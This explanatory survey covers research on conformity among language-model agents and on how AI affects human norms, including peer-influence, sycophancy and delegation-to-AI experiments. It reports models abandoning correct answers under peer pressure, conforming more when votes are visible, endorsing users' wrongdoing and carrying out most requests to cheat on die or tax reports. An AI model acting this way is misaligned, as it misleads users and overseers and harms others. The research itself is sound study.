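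Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. On a set of hard science questions with four options, the models scored only 36.9 percent. A model that could reliably answer 16 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same, and more than half of its correct answers would be guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. When four peers did so, the models still abandoned 14.7 percent of these answers on the exam questions and 34.4 percent on the hard set.

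A model that answers consistently can still be easily swayed by a peer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven models classify each text ten times alone, and ten times after reading one peer's opposing label and explanation. In a test of sarcasm, Google's Gemma 3 27B was consistent on about 98 percent of the texts. Yet its influence score was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (the peer had no effect) to 1 (the peer had the largest possible effect). The model had given over 90 percent of the texts the same label, so its consistency probably reflected a bias towards that label rather than an ability to recognise sarcasm.

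### Learning from peers or merely following them

A model can be right to switch to its peers' answer. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of one of two possible answers, and four peers, each right 70 percent of the time, all give the other. If the peers worked independently, their agreement favours their answer by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That outweighs the model's own 9 to 1, so it should switch. If three of the peers copied the first, their agreement favours their answer by only 2.3 to 1, and the model should keep its own.

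A model that always ignores its peers would get the best score on a test in which the peers are always wrong. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also took the questions that each model had got wrong alone and showed it peers who all gave the right answer. They call the share of its right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong its *Resistance*, and the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when they are right its *Receptivity*. A model that always follows its peers scores 0 percent on Resistance and 100 percent on Receptivity, and one that never follows them scores the reverse.

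On the exam questions, the models averaged 75 percent Resistance and 60 percent Receptivity. On short factual questions that they could rarely answer, they averaged 18 percent Resistance and 94 percent Receptivity. It is sensible for a model to follow its peers more when it knows less, but a model that gives up four out of five correct answers is clearly following them too much.

Another test is to change a detail that has no bearing on which answer is right, such as whether others can see the agent's vote. An agent that follows others only for information should vote the same way in either case. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave each model a private preference and then reported that others preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models conformed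 more when the prompt said that votes would carry names. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations, or that the group would go on working together.

This looks like what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence. The models may only be continuing the story as a person in it would behave, so the result does not show that they want acceptance. The prompt had also assigned their preference, so they were not giving up a choice of their own. But an agent that votes differently when its vote is public can distort a group's decision, whatever the reason.

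### Deference to a user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Training probably encourages it, because human raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Soffer and colleagues point out that this training does not reward a model for winning a peer's approval, so a test of sycophancy may not predict how a model treats its peers. The tester has to attribute the same view to a user and to a peer, and compare the model's responses.

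Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models answer moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then told each model that a position it had not chosen was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o came to favour the new position over its original one in 91 percent of cases when told the new position was its own, 44 percent when told it was the user's and 17 percent when told it was another AI's. The order was the same in the other older models, except for one that always favoured the new position when it was attributed to either the model itself or the user.

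Newer models were much less sensitive to the source of an answer. For GPT-5.4, attributing the answer to the model itself rather than to another AI made a difference of only 5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest testers should also check how an agent responds to a false record of what it said before, which can influence it more than a user or a peer can.

### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Seven peers gave the same wrong answer. In some trials the prompt divided the participants into groups: "Group Blue" and "Group Green", AI systems and humans, or different families of models. The table averages over the three divisions:

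| Who gives the wrong answer | Conformity when answering at once | Conformity after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group named | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| An in-group majority | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| An out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.6% |

When the models answered immediately, they adopted the wrong answer about twice as often from their own group as from another. Among Abrams and colleagues' students who answered aloud, the difference was sevenfold. When the models reasoned before answering, they conformed less in every row, and on average the remaining effects of group membership could be due to chance.

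A meaningless colour label had the largest effect. Conformity fell to 4.2 percent when the majority giving the wrong answer had the other colour. The models have no group of their own to protect, so they may have learned this from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

The conformity rate barely changed with a human majority, at 11.8 percent compared with 13.3 percent for peers with no group. Training the models to defer to humans may have kept them from discounting human opinions in the usual way. But the models may also have treated peers with no label as human, which would make the two conditions nearly the same.

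Unverified credentials affected conformity more than colours did. Conformity rose to 23.5 percent when the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as certified safe or trained to be safe. An agent in a real system may be unable to check such a claim, so the system's designer has to verify identities outside the conversation.

All 12 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. The percentages may be quite different for current systems, so it is safer to reuse the test than to rely on its results.

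### Whether one ally helps

One truthful ally was enough to free most of Asch's participants from the majority. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, an ally with no group label made no difference on average, whereas Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter reduced conformity by a third. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | 12-model study | 23-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Peers when one is correct | Six wrong, one right | Three wrong, one right |
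| Size of models, in billions of parameters | 3 to 72 | 14 to 70 |
| What the prompt calls the peers | Participants | AI assistants |
| What each peer states | A bare letter | A short sentence |
| Conformity without an ally | 13.3% | 22.8% (exam questions) |
| Conformity with one ally | 14.1% | 15.3% (exam questions) |

The first two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. One ally in four is a larger share than one in seven, and the closest match in Soffer and colleagues' data is two allies in seven. With two allies, conformity among their four largest models (at least 27 billion parameters each) fell from 7.1 to 4.3 percent, a drop of about 40 percent, similar to the one Hussain and Nielbo found. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it rose slightly, from 10.4 to 11.5 percent. These smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when it was close to losing its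 majority, as if they were counting votes.

The comparison is rough because the questions differed too. A cleaner test would give the same models the same questions and vary only the number of peers on each side.

It also matters whether the dissenter is right. When Hussain and Nielbo had the dissenter give a different wrong answer, the models kept their correct answers only 1.5 percentage points more often, which could be chance. Asch's participants benefited from any dissenter, but models seem to benefit from seeing the right answer, not from seeing disagreement. An agent assigned to object will therefore achieve little unless its objections are correct.

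A correct ally from the out-group can even increase conformity to an in-group majority that is wrong. Such an ally raised average conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. With an AI majority and a human ally, it rose from 17.4 to 20.0 percent. If this carries over to the software review, a human who joins the fifth agent's objection could make another agent slightly more likely to approve the faulty change.

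### What it costs to make an agent firmer

Designers can add an instruction to the prompt that tells a model to think for itself. Hussain and Nielbo tried several on the exam questions:

| Instruction | Change in Resistance, in points | Change in Receptivity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
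| Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change your answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |

The researchers wrote the last instruction to avoid this trade-off, but it failed like the others. An instruction can make a model rely more on its own answers, but it provides no new evidence about who is right, so the model rejects good advice along with bad.

The value of the third instruction depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose a model disagrees with unanimous peers, either it or they are right, and the model is right in a share *p* of cases. Per 100 such disagreements, the instruction saves 7.9*p* correct answers and loses 15.3(1 − *p*) corrections, so it helps only if *p* is above 15.3/23.2, or about 66 percent. It might suit a strong model with weak peers but would hurt a model weaker than its peers.

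Reasoning before answering helped only on some questions. In the 20 exam subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. In the other 37 subjects, which mostly require recall, neither changed significantly. On the hard science questions, which the models seldom solved, reasoning lowered Receptivity by 10 points.

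Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which could have biased the division, but a rater who knew nothing about the study and had only the written criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57. The result also makes sense, because a completed calculation is evidence that does not come from the peers. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halves conformity, but the peers in their study agreed only on wrong answers, so it could not detect this drawback.

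Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent record an answer before it sees anyone else's, and that the system combine these answers before any discussion. This protects the first judgements from peer influence while still letting agents accept later corrections. The procedure is a sensible default, though neither team tested it.

### Moral dilemmas among models

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so testers cannot say whether a model that changes its answer has corrected itself or made a mistake, but they can measure how much opposition it takes to change the answer. In another experiment, Wang and Koch had seven models judge moral dilemmas, read arguments from three peers and judge again. The peers were copies of the same model, and the researchers assigned each a position to defend. They counted a model as conforming if, after reading the arguments, it gave its initial answer a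 probability below 50 percent.

When all three peers opposed them, the five more capable models conformed in 41.5 percent of trials and the two less capable ones in 91.5 percent. But the more capable models differed widely from one another. GPT-5.4 lost 38 percentage points of confidence in its initial answer, about as much as the two weaker models, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 25. Most of the more capable models were also newer, so better training against sycophancy might explain the gap just as well as greater ability.

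Because the peers argued for their positions, some models may have changed their answers for good reasons. A tester could check this by showing the models the same positions without the arguments. If a model changes its answer just as often, the arguments made little difference.

Three of the five more capable models were more confident in their initial answer when one peer agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed, which would not happen if the models merely counted votes.

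### When every agent watches the others

In all these tests, the peers' answers stay fixed while one model reacts. In a group of real agents, each one that switches adds to the majority the next one sees. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism" or "cats" and "dogs". Most simulations used 50 copies of one model. At each step, the researchers picked a copy at random, listed the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose which of the two to support.

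They found that one formula fitted nearly all the results:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

- P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion.
- m is the balance of opinion in the group: the number of agents who hold the first opinion minus the number who hold the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split.
- β (beta) is how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random.
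- h is the agent's own bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

If β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks its preferred opinion 69 percent of the time, because β(m + h) is 0.4 and tanh(0.4) is 0.38. If 95 percent of the group hold the other opinion, m is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.9. Then β(m + h) is −1.4, tanh(−1.4) is −0.885, and the agent picks its preferred opinion only about 6 percent of the time.

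A group of these agents can therefore settle in either of two states. If it starts evenly split, nearly all members come to hold the preferred opinion. If 95 percent start with the other opinion, about 94 percent still hold it in the long run, even though every member is biased toward the preferred one. By the same formula, the group could stay stuck on the other opinion only if the bias, h, is below about 0.27. With a stronger bias, it would settle on the preferred opinion from any starting point.

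With β = 2, each additional percentage point of support for an opinion raises an agent's chance of choosing it by up to 2 percentage points, compared with about a third of a percentage point for people at the traffic light. A group can have two stable states only if β is above 1.

Testing agents one at a time cannot reveal β. Compare two invented agents:

| Situation | Agent with β = 2, h = 0.2 | Agent with β = 0.5, h = 0.8 |
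|---|---|---|
| Evenly split group | 69% choose the preferred opinion | 69% choose the preferred opinion |
| 95% hold the other opinion | 6% choose the preferred opinion | 48% choose the preferred opinion |

Two agents can score the same in a test with balanced opinions even if one nearly always gives in to a large majority and the other does so only about half the time. The tester therefore has to measure each agent at several levels of opposition. De Marzo and colleagues did this and used the fitted values to predict which groups would get stuck. Their predictions were largely correct when they started groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

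De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups "misaligned", meaning only that a group has settled against its own bias. The choice may be trivial, since the pairs include pizza and pasta. The researchers estimated h from choices made in groups, so they did not directly compare a group's opinion with what its members would say alone.

### How far a choice between two opinions resembles real work

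Agents in these simulations had to choose one of two short labels, with no context or arguments. They had no memory and were not shown their previous opinion. An agent reviewing software can read the code, run it, ask a question or decline to decide. Any of these should weaken the majority's influence, much as reasoning did on questions that a model could work out.

This may also explain why two studies conflict. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tend to follow the majority more, while Wang and Koch found that more capable models resist it better. Wang and Koch's models first formed their own view of a detailed dilemma. A model given only two labels and a list of names can base its answer on little except the list, and a more capable model may read the list more accurately.

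Real systems can also be worse than the simulations. Their agents may talk for hours, argue persuasively and repeat one another's mistakes. De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority's influence stayed the same or increased as groups grew to as many as 500 agents, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings they tried, but β and h shifted, so rewording a prompt could determine whether a group gets stuck.

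The fitted values therefore apply to one model, one prompt and one kind of choice. Groups of different models also need their own tests. Laustsen and colleagues found that how much one model influenced another depended more on the listener than on the speaker, and that some models became easier to sway when the peer was a different model, while others became harder. For the software review, the tester should test the five agents the company will use, with the tools they will have. Some of the changes should contain planted faults that only one agent can see, and others should be sound changes that one agent wrongly believes are faulty.

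## Checking how an agent's conduct affects people

When a delivery robot crosses on red, the pedestrians behind it see one more crossing. An agent among people is part of what they observe, so it can change the very norms that its designer wanted it to follow. It can do this by four routes:

- *Example.* The robot crosses, and people nearby do the same.
- *Opinion.* A chatbot tells a user that crossing on red is acceptable.
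- *Approval.* A man admits that he pulled his daughter across on red, and the chatbot assures him that he did nothing wrong.
- *Delegation.* A passenger tells his self-driving car to get him home as fast as possible, and the car runs the light for him.

Each way an agent can influence people needs its own check. Counting how people behave at the kerb can show whether they follow the robot's example, but it would probably miss how thousands of private conversations affect people's willingness to apologise.

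### Do people follow machines?

The traffic-light experiments give a rough idea of how much a machine's example could matter. Under the line fitted to participants' answers, 25 + 0.34 × believed compliance, people's compliance settles near 38 percent. If robots made up a fifth of the traffic at a crossing, and people gave a robot's example as much weight as a person's, compliance among the people would settle near 44 percent if the robots always waited and near 34 percent if they always crossed. If people gave a robot's example half as much weight as a person's, the figures would be 41 and 36 percent.

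Whether robots influence people's answers seems to depend on the person's age and the question. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Asch's line-matching task with 60 adults, who answered alone, after three people or after three small humanoid robots. The adults became less accurate when the people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did. With only 20 adults in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the robots, but not one as large as the effect of people.

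The robots did mislead children aged seven to nine. The 22 children who answered after the robots made more mistakes than the 21 who answered alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74 percent of the children's errors matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from random errors. The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Vollmer and colleagues had no condition in which other children answered first, so we do not know whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do.

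Later work on robots has produced broadly similar findings. The literature review in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* concludes that children under ten tend to conform to robots and that adults have resisted in many studies. It also cites research finding that the wish to fit in affected people more when the others were human, but that people accepted information from computers, robots and humans to a similar degree. If that is right, adults may resist robots when judging Asch's lines because they can see the answer for themselves, but may still follow a machine when they are unsure of the answer.

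*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) describes an experiment in which 103 students at a Polish university read about 20 people who had done something mildly wrong, such as a woman who spanked her child with a spatula over bad grades. The students first said privately, at home, whether each was mainly a good or a bad person. About two weeks later they answered again in a laboratory, after three people working with the researchers had contradicted their first answer. They switched to the group's view 43 percent of the time.

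Another 138 students, in Britain, gave their second answers in virtual reality, alongside three avatars. They switched 30 percent of the time when told that people controlled the avatars, and 26 percent when told that an AI did. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with conformity to the AI being anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 1 point higher. The larger gap between avatars and real people is hard to interpret, because the two experiments took place in different countries and the students in virtual reality pressed a button instead of speaking.

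The design shows who changed their answer, but it had no control group, so some students might have changed it anyway. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements made about a week apart correlate at 0.6 to 0.7. But even with a correlation of 0.65, 17.5 percent of people would change their answer without any pressure if opinion were evenly divided between two answers. If that happened here, then of the answers that would otherwise have stayed the same, real people changed about 31 percent, "human" avatars 15 percent and "AI" avatars 10 percent.

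The significance tests for the individual stories only measure whether more students switched from "good" to "bad" than the other way, so they can miss a large number of switches. For the story of a cheerleader who booed her own team, 56 of 103 students switched, but the P value was 0.89 because about as many switched in each direction. The students also gave their second answers in front of the group, and the researchers did not ask them again in private, so the experiment shows what people will say in the company of an AI but not what they believe a day later.

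The machines always outnumbered the students, but *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups whose members talked in pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took for AI, but this reluctance was weaker where agents made up much of the group. The task had no moral content. If the pattern holds for conduct, the influence of a few robots in a town could be a poor guide to the influence of many.

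### Assistants that take the user's side

A user who describes a quarrel to a chatbot usually wants to know whether he was in the right. Its answer can stand in for the opinion of friends who might have told him to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models nevertheless took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases. (These models include GPT-4o and others that newer ones have since replaced, so the rate may be different today.)

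The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising:

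| Experiment | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were about the same size whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the AI less. Labelling a reply "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect anyone.

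Participants also wrote a message to the other person. After criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after endorsement. This analysis was exploratory, but a message is closer to conduct than a rating is. If both sides of a quarrel asked for advice and responded independently at these rates, at least one would apologise or admit fault in 94 percent of quarrels after criticism (1 − 0.25² ≈ 0.94) and 75 percent after endorsement.

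These figures compare endorsement with criticism, and the experiments had no neutral reply. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. Being less willing to apologise may also not always be worse. The forum had found the participant's side at fault in the imagined disputes, but some participants in the real conflicts may well have been the ones wronged.

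Cheng and colleagues measured everything after a single reply or conversation and report no follow-up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a flattering, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks, and everyone completed a survey before the experiment began. This design can show whether the effects of flattery accumulate, and the title gives the researchers' conclusion. However, the experiment measured how people feel about their relationships, which may change without any change in how often they apologise.

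### Asking a machine to cheat

Someone who would not lie himself may let a machine do it for him. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 Americans report ten die rolls, for one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
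|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid feeling dishonest when they never have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" knows he is asking for a lie, but he can turn a dial towards profit without specifying how the machine should achieve it.

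The last figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting as a sensible compromise. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the way of counting does not explain the whole effect.

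Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which seems closer to writing rules than to turning a dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. In a second task, participants earned money and owed 35 percent of it to the Red Cross as a tax. They asked human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 percent.

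The agents who received the instructions differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 percent of these requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die task, 55 of the 390 participants (14 percent) asked a machine to cheat as much as possible. At these rates, about 13 of every 100 participants would get a machine to cheat fully, whereas only about 4 to 6 would have got a person to do so.

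The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The tests of safeguards may be more relevant today. Three of the four models still mostly cheated when the request came with a general reminder about honesty. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A company can't write a separate ban for every form of cheating, so it would have to train the model to recognise dishonest requests or ask users for more explicit instructions.

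Each experiment covered a short task, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether they cheated more afterwards. In other experiments, people who underestimated how much others lied became less honest once they saw the true figures. Lies told by machines could have the same effect if they are included in statistics that people take as a record of human conduct, such as average expense claims.

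### What to measure before and after release

To tell whether a norm has shifted, a company needs the same separate records of conduct, opinion and expectations as any other study of norms, and it has to start before the agent arrives. It also has to know what the agent itself does. Researchers have taken several of these measurements, mostly in experiments:

| What to measure | Closest existing measurement |
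|---|---|
| How often the agent endorses misconduct | Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models |
| How often it carries out dishonest requests | Köbis and colleagues tested four models |
| What people do, with the agent nearby and without it | *Who will you imitate?* used video of children playing with a robot |
| What people privately think is right | Bocian and colleagues asked before exposure, and Cheng and colleagues only after it |
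| What people believe others do and approve of | Not among the main outcomes of Bocian, Cheng or Köbis |
| The same things among people without the agent | The three-week chatbot experiment had a group with no AI |

All of these studies recruited participants for an experiment, and none followed a town or workplace as people there began using a commercial product. Cheng and colleagues recommend audits before release and offer their tests for continuous monitoring. Because these tests measure only the model's behaviour, a company could pass them every month without learning whether its users apologise less.

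User ratings are a poor measure of how an agent affects people. Cheng's participants rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13 percent more inclined to return for advice, so users can become more satisfied while becoming less willing to apologise. People's reports of their own conduct can also mislead. In *Who will you imitate?*, children said they had copied the robot more than the video showed.

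A before-and-after comparison in one place cannot separate the agent's effect from that of a new law or a hard winter. If a company plans to release delivery robots in 20 districts over a year, it can randomise the order and compare the early districts with those still waiting. Such studies also need large counts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 38 to 44 percent in one district, observers must watch about 1,050 pedestrians before the release and as many after it. With a comparison district, they need about 2,100 in each of the four counts, before and after in both districts, and more if people who cross together copy one another. Detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 37,000 pedestrians per count, even without a comparison district.

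Small changes in conduct will therefore often go unnoticed, so it is worth asking about expectations too, since these can change sooner. Suppose residents privately disapprove of crossing on red as much as before but now believe their neighbours have stopped minding. The robots have then helped to create pluralistic ignorance, and the company could publish the share of residents who actually disapprove as well as reprogram the robots. If private opinions have changed too, publishing that figure would only confirm the new norm.

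The company should also keep the original survey, because an agent that continues to learn from people will partly learn from its own influence on them. If a robot crosses on red, sees more people cross, and then lowers its estimate that the town has a norm of waiting, it is counting the effect of its own example as evidence about the town. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* tracked how far people's wording moved towards the agents' and how far the agents' wording moved towards people's.
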